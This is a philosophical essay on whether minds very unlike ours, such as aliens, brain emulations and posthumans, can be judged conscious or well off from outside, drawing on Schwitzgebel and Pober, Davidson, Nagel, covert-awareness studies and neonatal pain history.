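Another objection is that whether we are privileged with respect to consciousness depends on the reference class, the group with which we compare ourselves. We are obviously privileged among things that contain carbon, because they include lumps of coal. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that the principle applies only where we lack evidence. We already know that coal differs from us in this respect, but we have no direct evidence about whether sophisticated aliens do.

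A harder version of this objection is that only a conscious being can find itself conscious, so our own consciousness may not be evidence of how common consciousness is. Suppose either all of the thousand species are conscious or exactly one is. If we treat our species as a random pick from all thousand, we are a thousand times more likely to be conscious if they all are. But if we treat it as a random pick from only the conscious species, we are certain to be conscious either way, so our consciousness favours neither hypothesis.

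Schwitzgebel and Pober consider both approaches and adopt the first, in which behaviour alone makes a being an "observer". They say the second would make the principle useless for their question, which explains their choice but gives little reason to think it correct. In the blog post, Schwitzgebel imagines visitors with a consciousness detector who find no consciousness in species after species and are then astonished to find it in humans. But the visitors sample species from outside, and we didn't choose ourselves that way, so the argument is less secure than Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest. Rejecting it still doesn't give anyone an argument that the aliens lack consciousness.

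The default is also only a starting point. Schwitzgebel and Pober would withdraw it if a species showed no flexible learning or no sign of representing itself, or if its members turned out to be made of undifferentiated wood. It concerns only consciousness, so the reasoners who feel nothing good or bad would easily qualify, and whether they matter would still be an open question.

The default may not apply to the builders, because nobody can tell whether they pursue goals or communicate. But an observer who fails to establish a sufficient condition for presuming consciousness has not shown that the builders are unconscious.

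### Mimics

Another reason to withdraw the default is that the being may be a consciousness mimic, a system designed or selected to show the outward signs of consciousness to an audience. Schwitzgebel and Pober explain the idea with butterflies. Monarchs are toxic, and predators avoid their wing pattern. Viceroys evolved a similar pattern because predators avoid it. The pattern is a reliable sign of poison in monarchs but not in viceroys, because the benefit of looking like a monarch is enough to explain why viceroys have it.

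A toy that plays the word "hello" has the same structure. When humans say "hello", they normally intend to greet someone. The toy makes the sound because its designers expected children to hear it as a greeting, so nobody can infer from the sound that the toy intends anything. Children learning to talk also copy adults, but this is usually not mimicry in the relevant sense, because a child who demands food, for example, does so because she wants it.

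Schwitzgebel and Pober apply this to large language models. In the first stage of training, developers reward a model only for matching patterns in human text. Different texts would have led to different output, even if the world had been the same. Later training can reward true answers and successful actions, so current models are not pure mimics, but Schwitzgebel and Pober think that their humanlike output still comes mainly from the first stage. They conclude that we can't infer consciousness from this output as we would if a human had written the same words. They leave open whether language models are conscious, and accept that further evidence might show that some are.

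The history of an alien or a robot can be evidence of whether anyone is there, even if that history doesn't matter in itself. So it can be reasonable to treat the two differently when they behave in the same way, though this may seem unfair. Similarly, a shopkeeper may reasonably trust a banknote from a cash machine and doubt an identical-looking one from a known forger, even though the forger sometimes carries real money.

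A mimic may also have to acquire the feature it imitates if its audience is hard to fool. Schwitzgebel and Pober note that the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. They expect mimics to be rare among aliens, since mimicry requires something to imitate, an audience and a special kind of pressure. If aliens sent out robotic probes, they would presumably design the probes to explore and to repair themselves, not to impress an audience.

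On this definition, the emulations that care only for work are not mimics, because their outward signs of consciousness come from inner workings copied from a brain. The machines in Bostrom's uninhabited society are not mimics either, because competition selected them for output and not for seeming alive. They pursue goals, communicate and cooperate, so an observer would have to presume they were conscious unless she found a serious deficit.

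### Whether the material matters

Suppose the observer learns what the aliens are made of, and it is nothing like a human brain. She might take this as the striking difference that cancels the default. Philosophers call the physical material in which a mind exists its substrate, and they disagree about how much the substrate can vary.

Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that substrates can vary a good deal, and that those of the same thousand species differ substantially. All known life on Earth builds its proteins mainly from 20 amino acids, but the same elements would allow about 10^54 different sets of amino acids, and researchers have found thousands that do as well as ours on certain measures. Other environments might favour other elements. In sulphuric acid, which occurs in the clouds of Venus, silicon can form many more stable compounds than in water, although life with a silicon backbone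 instead of a carbon one is "almost certainly impossible", according to one analysis they cite.

They then ask whether simple life with an unusual chemistry could evolve into sophisticated life. Sophisticated life would need large bodies with specialised cells, including some that send signals quickly and change their responses over time. They see no reason why only our chemistry could provide these. If at least 20% of the thousand species are conscious, as they suppose on Copernican grounds, it would be odd for all 200 to share our chemistry.

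Their main opponents, the philosophers Ned Block, Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith, have mostly attacked a different argument for the same conclusion, according to Pober and Schwitzgebel. In that argument, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. The person would keep reporting the same experiences, so a silicon brain could presumably be conscious. The critics reply that no chip could do exactly the same job. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals, nitric oxide carries signals by diffusing freely through cell membranes, and blood flow and supporting cells also affect what a neuron does. Probably only another biological neuron could do all of this.

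Pober and Schwitzgebel agree, but answer that the criticism shows at most that *humanlike* consciousness needs something like human neurons. It doesn't address minds whose experiences are nothing like ours. They report that Block goes further and holds that similarity to humans at the right level of description is our only sufficient ground for attributing consciousness to anything else. On his view, inference by analogy is the only method. But even if Block is right, we would only lack a good reason to call a very different alien conscious, and would need a further reason to call it unconscious.

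Pober and Schwitzgebel's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because they count even a different set of amino acids as a substantially different substrate. Computer chips differ from us much more than that, and the two disagree about them. Pober thinks we should assume that current chips can't support consciousness until we have some reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel sees no reason to exclude chips if they can support sophisticated enough behaviour. So accepting their argument about aliens doesn't settle whether the emulations are conscious.

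### When absence can be shown without interpretation

People sometimes conclude that nobody is there without decoding anything. Their argument needs the premises that consciousness requires some feature and that the thing they are judging lacks it. Physical inspection can often establish the second premise, but the first requires a theory of consciousness.

A rock is the easiest case. People can see without interpreting it that it has no behaviour, no memory and no parts that exchange signals. To conclude that it isn't conscious, they still need a theory, but the theory only has to say that consciousness needs some kind of organised activity. Muehlhauser notes that some panpsychists, who think that consciousness is present throughout nature, would say that a rock is conscious.

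Judging that a lookup table isn't conscious takes a little more theory. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding the conversation so far in an enormous list and printing the reply stored next to it. An engineer who opened the machine could see how it worked without understanding a word of the language. To conclude that it wasn't conscious, she would have to assume that consciousness depends on how a system produces its behaviour and not only on the behaviour.

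A machine that converses by lookup table is unlikely to turn up in a real society. If each speaker could choose among 1,000 remarks at every turn, a table for a conversation of twenty turns would need about 10^60 entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that such machines could never evolve. An observer who finds fluent conversation can therefore usually rule out a lookup table, so she can't use one to argue that nobody is there.

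It would be more useful to know some subtler feature that every conscious being must have. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) lists ten candidates. One is unity, meaning that all of a subject's experiences at one time belong to a single larger experience. Another is access, meaning that an experience is available for reasoning, memory and report. Others include a sense of oneself as a subject and being in a position to know about one's own experiences. If unity is essential, a loose colony of modules in Bostrom's society could not be a single conscious subject, although a module within it might be.

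Schwitzgebel argues that neither introspection nor analysis of the concept of consciousness can establish which of the ten are essential. Experiments on humans can't easily establish this either, because they show only what human consciousness requires. Someone who had studied only birds might wrongly conclude that flight requires feathers, when bats fly without them.

A verdict of this kind can't be much more certain than the theory behind it. Suppose an observer is certain that a society lacks unity, but would otherwise give it an even chance of being conscious. Her estimate falls to 5% if she is 90% sure that consciousness requires unity, but only to 20% if she is 60% sure, however carefully she has examined the society.

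### How much a failed search shows

Without such a theory, an observer has to look for signs of consciousness and decide what it means if she finds none. Suppose 100 of 200 societies are conscious, and a test never gives a positive result for an unconscious one. If the test detects 95% of the conscious societies, 105 societies test negative, 5 of them conscious, so a society that tests negative has about a 5% chance of being conscious. If the test detects only 40% of conscious societies this strange, 160 test negative, 60 of them conscious, and the chance is 37.5%.

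A test for consciousness can come back negative because the mind isn't conscious or because the test missed its consciousness, so an observer needs to know how often the test detects consciousness when it is present. To measure that rate, researchers need a group of minds they already know to be conscious, and nobody has such a group for minds very unlike ours.

She can't avoid this by assuming that the test probably works. Suppose she thinks the test is equally likely to detect 95% of these minds or none of them. Its average detection rate is then 47.5%, and a negative result leaves about a 34% chance that someone is there.

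Repeating the search for minds unlike ours helps only if the tests fail for different reasons. Five independent tests that each detect 40% of these minds would together miss only about 8% of them. But if all five tests look for something like a nervous system, they will all miss minds that have nothing like one.

False positives make both positive and negative results less reliable. If the test that detects 40% of conscious societies also gives a positive result for 20% of unconscious ones, a positive result means a 67% chance of consciousness. A negative result leaves a 43% chance, compared with 37.5% if there were no false positives.

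### Patients who could not respond

Doctors face a version of this problem with patients who have severe brain injuries. Some are awake but show no sign of awareness, which doctors call the vegetative state. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) describes the first known case of a hidden response, from 2006. When researchers asked a young woman with this diagnosis to imagine playing tennis, her brain activity matched that of healthy people doing the same. In a later study, one patient answered yes-or-no questions about their life by imagining one thing for yes and another for no.

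In the largest of these studies, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) tested 353 adults at six centres. They used a standard bedside examination to see whether each patient obeyed spoken commands. They also asked patients to do things such as imagine opening and closing a hand, and looked for a response with a brain scanner (functional MRI), electrodes on the scalp (EEG), or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) showed a response in their brain activity.

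Doctors had already seen some sign of awareness in 32 of the 60 patients, such as following an object with their eyes. The other 28 were among 140 patients whom doctors had classified as comatose or vegetative after a bedside examination. If the brain tests were right, the examination missed a responsive mind in at least one in five of those 140.

The study also included 112 patients who visibly followed commands. The brain tests found a response in only 43 of them. This detection rate of 38% is close to the pessimistic figure in the calculation above, even though these patients understood the language of the test. Bodien and colleagues think the rate is low because the tasks are demanding, since a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep up the effort for minutes. A mind that knew no human language would fail because it could not understand the instruction.

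If the tests detected the same 38% of capable patients among the 241, and gave no false positives, then about 65% of the 241 could follow commands. This estimate is rough, and the assumption of an equal detection rate is doubtful because patients who can't respond visibly may differ from those who can. The sample also wasn't random, and the share of patients with hidden responses varied from 2% to 45% between centres. Other estimates are lower. Schnakers and colleagues cite meta-analyses which estimate that 14–17% of vegetative patients are covertly aware. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool*, a 2026 review of a method that shines light through the skull, reports a study that found covert awareness in 7 of 50 unresponsive patients.

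The assumption about false positives now looks doubtful too. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published methods for finding hidden responses in EEG recordings. They ran them on recordings from 974 patients who had received no commands, so every positive result was false. Seven methods gave positive results for 0–6.9% of patients and the other three for 14–23%, and the pattern held in 730 new patients. Repeated runs produced more false positives, with one method flagging 14% of patients after a single run and 63% after seven.

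These were reconstructions, so the original software may behave differently. But one of the three comes from a 2011 paper that Bodien and colleagues cite as a source for their methods, and some of their 60 patients may have been false positives. If the tests had a false-positive rate of 20%, the estimated share of patients who could follow commands would drop from 65% to about 27%. Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected a statistical error in the 2011 method. The corrected version flagged under 1% of new patients who had received no commands, and it still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining a movement.

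Researchers can find and correct such errors because they have healthy volunteers who can say what they were imagining, and recordings from people who were given no command, but they would have neither with aliens.

### Newborns

Unlike the patients, newborn babies show the usual signs of pain, crying and pulling away when something hurts them, but doctors explained these signs away. According to *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Methods, Such as Breastfeeding, to Mitigate Pain*, health professionals in the 1980s still took newborns' reactions to be muscle reflexes. *Frontiers in Pain Research* reports that surgeons performed open-heart operations on newborns under little more than a muscle relaxant and nitrous oxide, which is a weak anaesthetic. A muscle relaxant stops a baby from moving without relieving pain, so it removed the signs that might have changed the surgeons' minds.

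It is not clear how many doctors believed that newborns felt nothing. *Fetal Pain*, a review of the later debate about fetuses, says that many clinicians who operated without adequate pain relief in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates, not evidence that newborns could not feel pain. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* reports surveys of children's anaesthetists in Britain and Ireland. In the first, only 7–13% of respondents thought that newborns felt no pain, depending on how the survey described the babies. Seven years later, none did. So some of the harm came from doctors who thought a baby could probably feel pain but judged the drugs too dangerous.

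Doctors changed their practice after researchers measured something other than crying. *Fetal Pain* credits the change to a 1987 paper by Anand and Hickey, which helped to establish that newborns have strong physiological stress responses to painful procedures and that babies given adequate anaesthesia had fewer complications and deaths. Although a committed sceptic could have called the stress responses reflexes too, doctors already knew that such responses usually accompany pain in adults, and the drugs helped the babies.

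Doctors who accept that newborns feel pain can still fail to recognise when a particular procedure hurts them. In a survey of Nigerian newborn units, all the staff who responded agreed that newborns feel pain, but fewer than 20% of the doctors recognised it in procedures such as drawing blood from a vein.

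## Whether a mind could be beyond human interpretation

A brain test can miss a patient's experiences, and surgeons can explain away a baby's cries. Some philosophers have given a reason to think that language is different, and that if humans could never make sense of what a being says, it isn't saying anything. This would turn the argument from lack of understanding around. Failing to understand the builders would no longer be a reason to withhold judgement about them, because it would itself be evidence that they have no minds. The argument might go like this:

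1. Anything with a mind worth caring about has fairly complex beliefs and desires.
2. A being can have complex beliefs and desires only if it has a language.
3. Something is a language only if humans could translate it.
4. Humans cannot translate anything the builders do.
5. So the builders have no minds worth caring about.

The third step comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who built on the work of W. V. O. Quine.

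### Translating without a dictionary

Quine asked how a linguist could translate the language of a people no outsider had ever met, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by saying "gavagai" at other times and seeing whether people agree. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are its attached parts and a brief stage of its life, and the word might mean any of these. Quine concluded that several incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers did, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

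Quine also thought the linguist would inevitably read her own habits into the language she was translating. Humans talk about the world as a collection of separate objects, and Quine wrote that translators are "bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own". Davidson (1974) quotes this passage in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. Quine still allowed that speakers of a remote language might think in a pattern that nobody had yet imagined. Davidson argued that we can't make good sense of this possibility.

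### Davidson's argument

Davidson argued against the idea that two groups could have different conceptual schemes, meaning systems of concepts so different that one group's thoughts have no counterparts in the other's. He assumed that people share a scheme if they can translate each other's languages. Speakers with a completely alien scheme would therefore have a language that humans couldn't translate at all, and Davidson asked what would make it a language.

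One quick answer is that nothing could, because any evidence that humans can't interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson believed the conclusion, but he thought this answer merely laid it down as a rule. His own argument has roughly these steps:

1. If a language could be untranslatable, something other than translatability would have to make it a language. The usual proposals are that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
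2. Only a collection of things can be organised. Someone can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but it makes no sense to organise the closet and leave its contents alone. If aliens organise the same things that humans talk about, humans can translate some of what they say.
3. To fit all the evidence there could ever be is simply to be true. So an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.
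4. We don't understand what it is for sentences to be true independently of translation.
5. So we can't make sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable.

For the fourth step, Davidson relied on the logician Alfred Tarski. According to Tarski, a satisfactory theory of truth for German, written in English, has to imply a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white" for every German sentence. The second half of each statement translates the German sentence. Davidson thought this requirement captured our best intuition about how people use the concept of truth.

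Someone might argue in stages that a language could be untranslatable for us. Suppose that English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but English speakers can't translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him. This reply is not very convincing, because if our translations of Saturnian had worked for years on every other subject, we would have some reason to trust them on this one, much as people trust a mathematician who says that a colleague's unreadable proof makes sense.

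Davidson also considered languages that humans could translate only in part, and his answer relies on the principle of charity. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." She may have mistaken one kind of boat for another, or she may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If she has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. An interpreter who starts out knowing neither what people believe nor what they mean has this problem with every sentence, because she needs each to work out the other. Davidson thought she had to be charitable and assume that they were right about most things, because otherwise she could never identify their meanings or their mistakes. He concluded that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts or beliefs.

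He drew no moral conclusion from this. He also refused to conclude that all speakers share a single scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of them being the same.

His method is also hard to apply to the builders. It relies on the sentences a speaker accepts as true, but an observer of the builders can't pick out a sentence or tell acceptance from rejection. Saying that she had tried to interpret them and failed would be misleading, because she would have nothing to interpret yet.

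### Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replied that Davidson was committed to a form of idealism, the view that whatever exists must be something that beings like us could conceive. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) explains that Nagel imagines people who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old and so could never grasp some things that other humans know. He then imagines beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above theirs. These beings might understand things that no human ever could.

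One of the permanent nine-year-olds would be wrong to decide that adults discussing calculus were only making noises. Ordinary human adults seem to have no better reason than she does to be confident that they could follow everything anyone could say.

However, the nine-year-olds would understand much of what adults said, so they would know that the adults were talking. Davidson could say that they recognise the hard parts as language only because they can translate the easy parts. So Nagel's example makes it plausible that humans could fail to understand much of an alien language, but it doesn't describe a language they couldn't understand at all. James's fox terrier is closer to that, since it sees no meaning in its owner's reading. Davidson might answer that the terrier has no language, and that any creature with a language could in principle translate any other language. That may be true,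 but he would need to show that having a language makes so large a difference.

Edward objects instead that Nagel explains why it is natural to believe that some truths are beyond us, but doesn't address Davidson's reason for denying it, the appeal to Tarski. He compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive. This seems a little harsh, because a good example can cast doubt on an argument before anyone has found the faulty step. The appeal to Tarski also looks open to question. Tarski's test is a way to check a theory of truth written in a language we know, and it doesn't follow that a sentence needs a translation to be true.

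In Edward's example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that one of them could force checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate it on the board. The child knows every word in the explanation, such as "king" and "move", but still can't follow it, and tests suggest that this child never will. So a person may be unable to understand a truth even when it is stated in their own language. In the same way, a sentence spoken by superior beings might have a correct English translation that no human could understand.

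Davidson and Nagel could both be right. Davidson denies that there are truths that can be stated only in another language, and Nagel says that some truths may be beyond human understanding. An alien proof might consist of a trillion steps, each of which a schoolchild could read. At one step per second, reading it would take more than 30,000 years. A linguist could still have good reason to trust a translation of it, because she could test the same vocabulary and grammar on shorter sentences. So even if Davidson is right that every language is translatable, an observer can't conclude that aliens have no language just because no human could understand what they say.

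### What the talking lion supports

People who think we cannot understand alien minds often quote a remark from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*: "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Sandis (2025) writes in *Understanding the Lion for Real* that the remark has had an "incredibly muddled reception". A typical critic objects that Wittgenstein should have observed some animals, since lions do communicate and people can learn much of what they communicate.

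This complaint treats the remark as a prediction about lions, but the lines just before it suggest another reading. Wittgenstein describes someone who comes to a country with entirely strange traditions and doesn't understand the people, even though she has mastered their language. He adds that not knowing what they are saying to themselves isn't the reason. She can translate each sentence but can't tell why anyone would say it or whether it was a joke or an insult, because she doesn't share their way of life.

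On this reading, Wittgenstein's remark supports the view that translating someone's words may not be enough to understand them. It doesn't support the view that an unintelligible being has no mind, because the lion in the example is talking, and we could misunderstand it only if it had a mind. The remark also doesn't show that the difficulty would be permanent. Visitors to a strange country often learn its customs after some years. Learning a lion's way of life would presumably be harder, but the remark contains no argument that it would be impossible.

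"Understanding" can also mean something much less demanding. The philosopher Mary Hesse wrote that the thoughts of an alien culture might be so foreign that she could claim to understand her dog better, or even her chrysanthemums. Kerr points out in *Radical Alternatives* that understanding the dog here means being able to teach it tricks and predict its visible behaviour. Hesse could presumably predict the chrysanthemums better still, but nobody would infer that they had minds or that the people did not. So an observer who can't predict the builders hasn't learned much about whether they have minds.

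### Failure so far and failure in principle

The argument against the builders requires that humans could never translate them, but observers can only report that nobody has done it yet. Archaeologists found clay tablets in a script called Linear B on Crete in 1900, and nobody could read them until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952. Those fifty years of failure didn't show that the marks were meaningless. Scholars did have good reasons to think the marks were writing, because they knew that humans had made them and what human writing tends to look like. Observers of the builders would have less evidence that there was anything to decipher, but if there was, they would also have less reason to expect to decipher it quickly.

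It is hard to see how anyone could establish that translation was impossible in principle. More years of trying would not be enough, and neither would finding that the builders' signals looked random, since a well-encrypted message also looks random to anyone without the key. An observer might find a simple physical process that completely explained the patterns, and conclude that no one was using them to communicate. This could be a good argument, although some possible agents might also look like simple physics from outside. But the evidence against a language would be the physical explanation, and the failure to translate would add very little to it.

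In the argument's third step, something counts as a language only if it can be translated in principle, so the fourth step has to mean that the builders can't be translated even in principle. An observer could hardly know that unless she already had other grounds for thinking that they weren't saying anything. If the fourth step means only that humans have failed to translate them so far, she can know this, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

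### Whether pain needs a language

Even if Davidson is right and the observer has somehow established that the builders have no language, it wouldn't follow that they have no beliefs or desires. Davidson says that an interpreter can't draw fine distinctions between a being's beliefs without understanding its speech. We can't say, for instance, whether a dog believes that its owner is at the door or that the person who feeds it is at the door. But we can say that the dog wants to get to the lamp-post, and a simple desire like this might be enough for the dog to have interests.

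The first step, that a mind worth caring about has complex beliefs and desires, is even weaker. If sentience is enough for a being to matter, a being that feels pain matters even if it has no beliefs. Doctors came to accept that newborn babies feel pain, even though newborns have no language to translate.

One could object that Davidson's reasoning also applies to experience. Borgoni and Pedroso, in *Is Nagel Davidsonible?*, ask whether an account of subjective experience like Nagel's can survive it. They describe that account as one on which the world is free of points of view but accessible from many of them. Davidson argued that this picture relies on the division between schemes and content that he rejected. If he is right, Nagel may need a different theory of experience, but it wouldn't follow that there are no experiences. In the 1974 paper, Davidson mentions stubbing a toe and having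 a sensation of warmth as ordinary events, and he gives no reason to think that only speakers can have such sensations.

The argument about language is much less plausible when applied to pain. It would say that nothing could count as evidence of a pain that humans could never recognise, so perhaps there is no such pain. People use languages to communicate, so it may be part of being a language that others could in principle learn it. But pain doesn't depend on anyone else recognising it. What newborns felt during surgery under a muscle relaxant would have been just as real if nobody had ever discovered it.

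Humans can also be confident that an experience occurs without being able to imagine it. In a 1974 paper, Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, and in *The View from Nowhere* he considers how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach. Reviewing the book in the London Review of Books (*A Passion for the Beyond*), Bernard Williams says that we believe other creatures have experiences analogous to ours, even though we don't understand what those experiences are like in the way we understand our own. This belief makes sense even if it is wrong about the cockroach.

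Pain can even be easier to recognise than a thought is to interpret. Shortly before the remark about the lion, Wittgenstein says that when he sees someone writhing in pain from an obvious cause, he doesn't think the person's feelings are hidden from him. He can detect a mind in this case without having to interpret it, though this wouldn't help with the builders, who may not have bodies that can writhe.

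### Roden's posthumans

The philosopher David Roden, in *Posthuman Life* (2014), takes seriously the possibility that our descendants will be very hard to understand. He claims only that such beings could exist, not that this would be good. He first has to say what would make them posthuman, since a descendant with odd habits or a few implants might still be human.

Roden answers with the disconnection thesis. Humans depend on their tools, institutions and domesticated animals, and he calls the whole system the "Wide Human". According to a blog review, *The King of Weird Futures*, something is posthuman only if it or its ancestors came from the Wide Human and it now acts outside that system, where it can have purposes that humans did not set. Factory machines that serve human customers would still belong to the Wide Human. If they began to maintain themselves and pursue their own ends, they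 would have disconnected. The thesis defines posthumans by their origin and their relation to human society, and leaves open what they think or feel.

Some philosophers would argue that we could still understand posthumans if they used language and acted in the same world as humans, even if they interpreted that world differently. According to the review of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Roden answers with the idea of "dark phenomenology", meaning experiences that affect what a person feels or does without making her any better able to describe them. For example, someone may see that two shades of blue are different when they are side by side, but be unable to say a minute later which of the two she is looking at. Roden thinks that human perception and our experience of time both have such dark aspects. If we can't fully describe our own experiences, we shouldn't assume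 that describing experience will reveal what every possible mind has to be like.

This is a good reason to doubt that interpretation could reveal everything about a mind. An observer might translate every word a posthuman said and still learn nothing about some of its experiences, because the posthuman couldn't report them. But the example of dark experience comes from people who are otherwise easy to understand, and researchers can study its effects on their behaviour, so it doesn't show that a mind could be entirely dark. Roden rebuts one argument that posthumans would have to be intelligible to us, but they still might be.

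Roden also denies that humans can judge in advance whether posthumans would be worth having. We don't know how they would assess the world, and their assessments may not involve anything like our subjectivity or morality. On the review's reading of Roden, we can find out whether a posthuman future is desirable only by creating posthumans. An apparent moral danger might turn out to be a chance to explore what Roden calls "morally considerable states of being of which we are currently unaware".

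The reviewer admires the book but objects that posthumans might be agents without being moral agents, in which case humans may be unable to include them in their moral community. Roden suggests that posthumans might reflect and deliberate better than humans and so be more moral, but the reviewer thinks this leaves out moral motivation and emotion. The reviewer also finds the book's optimistic ending somewhat surprising, because Roden argues that technology is no longer fully under human control and that people may recognise a dangerous technology only when it is too late.

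Making posthumans in order to evaluate them has a further difficulty. If they were as strange as Roden allows, humans could meet them and still not know how to judge them. Humans might do better by becoming posthuman themselves, but they might then approve of the result only because the change had altered their standards. Roden's position is less useful as a method of evaluation than as a warning against confidently praising posthumans or confidently calling them morally empty.

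### What this means for the builders

Roden tries to define agency without relying on human psychology. He defines it in terms of what he calls functionally autonomous systems, so even nonliving things could be agents. An observer might be able to find out whether the structures around the star repaired themselves or found new uses for their parts, even if she couldn't interpret the builders and had no idea what the structures were for. If they did, she would have some evidence of agency. She would still need to decide whether this kind of agency matters morally, because many simple organisms also maintain themselves.

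Like a failed test for consciousness, a failure to interpret the builders is only weak evidence that they lack minds if success was never likely. Suppose she begins with a 50% chance that the structures involve no minds, a 25% chance that they involve minds humans could interpret within a century, and a 25% chance that they involve minds humans could never interpret. After a century of failure she should rule out the second possibility, which lowers the chance that minds are present from 50% to about 33%, but another century of failure wouldn't lower it further.

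Davidson's argument might lower this probability, since she may think that some of those uninterpretable minds would have to speak an untranslatable language. Suppose that half of the remaining 25% is speakers like this and half is beings with feelings but no language. If Davidson persuades her to rule out all the speakers, there is still a 20% chance that the builders can feel something.

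## Judging from outside how good a life is

An observer who was sure that a being had experiences might still have no idea how well its life was going. People usually judge how others are doing by imagining themselves in their place, which works fairly well between friends with similar bodies and histories. It may not work at all for minds unlike their own, so anyone who wants to call the lives of such beings barren or miserable needs another way to tell.

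### What the bat example shows

The best-known account of where imagination fails is Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Nagel chose bats because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, but they perceive the world mainly by sonar. A bat shrieks and detects the distance, size, shape and motion of objects from the echoes. A person who tries to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day learns only what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. She can imagine only by adding to or subtracting from her own experiences, and that won't produce a bat's.

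Nagel still thought that we can infer general types of experience from an animal's structure and behaviour, and that bats feel some versions of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But he thought we can't conceive of the specific character of these experiences. In a note he added that understanding comes in degrees. Some blind people detect nearby objects by making clicks, and someone who knew what that was like might imagine very roughly what bat sonar is like.

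Knowing the general type of an experience may be enough for a rough judgement about welfare. Someone who knows that a bat is in pain knows that something is going badly for it, much as a doctor can know this about a patient with a kind of headache she has never had. It is harder to judge how bad the pain is. But Nagel expected that some conscious life on other planets would not fit even our most general terms for experience. If an observer can't tell whether an alien's state is more like pain or joy, she can't make even a rough judgement about its welfare.

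If humans couldn't tell what an alien's experience was like, that wouldn't be evidence that its life was dull. Nagel imagined Martians who try and fail to form an idea of human experience. They would be wrong to conclude that humans have only a few general types of mental state, such as perception and appetite. We know this because we know what being human is like.

Nagel hoped that people might one day develop an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences to beings who couldn't have them. It might explain something of sight to a person blind from birth. He thought the structure of perception would be the easiest part to describe. Describing that structure might not help much in judging welfare, because even a complete description of how an alien's experiences resemble one another might not show which ones it was glad to have.

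### Valuing what one has not experienced

L. A. Paul argues that people can't put a value on an experience if they don't know what it is like. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies this to the decision to have a first child. She starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When Mary finally sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if a person can find out what it is like only by having it. Her argument is roughly this:

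1. To choose rationally, a person has to estimate how good each outcome would be.
2. If she is choosing by what an outcome would be like for her, its value depends on what it would be like.
3. She can't know what an epistemically transformative experience is like before she has it.
4. So she can't give it even an approximate value, and can't choose rationally on this basis.

Paul thinks that listening to parents doesn't solve the problem. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she compares the choice to become a parent with an invitation to become a vampire. A friend who has already accepted says he is very happy and that only vampires can understand the value of being one. But the change might have twisted his desires, so it is unclear how much his advice is worth.

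Paul writes about choices people make for themselves, but people also make such choices for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of surgery that provides a new sense, which some people have to accept or refuse on someone else's behalf. If nobody can judge the value of an experience without knowing what it is like, an observer can't say how good an emulation's life is for the emulation.

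Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Most people have never been tortured or spent a year in solitary confinement, but they can rationally judge that both would be terrible. They can learn this from testimony, from how others behave, and from partly similar experiences of their own. Suppose a fair offers a rare experience in a "Mystery Closet", and thousands of customers all say they greatly valued it. A visitor who has no idea what happens in the closet still has good reason to expect that she would value it too.

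Dougherty and colleagues also point out that two people can have the same taste in their mouths and value it differently. So an observer who imagined an alien's experience perfectly might still misjudge its value, because she might dislike something the alien enjoys.

I think this reply refutes the general claim that nobody can value an experience they haven't had. In one way it works even better when the question is about other people, because Mary has to assume that she resembles the other customers, while someone who only wants to know whether *they* enjoyed the closet doesn't. That person still has to understand what the customers say and have some reason to believe it. This may be possible with the emulations, but nobody has identified any testimony from the builders.

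### How outsiders judge disabled lives

Disability is a good test of outside judgement because researchers can compare outsiders' views with what disabled people say about their own lives. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outside observers seem to think such lives undesirable.

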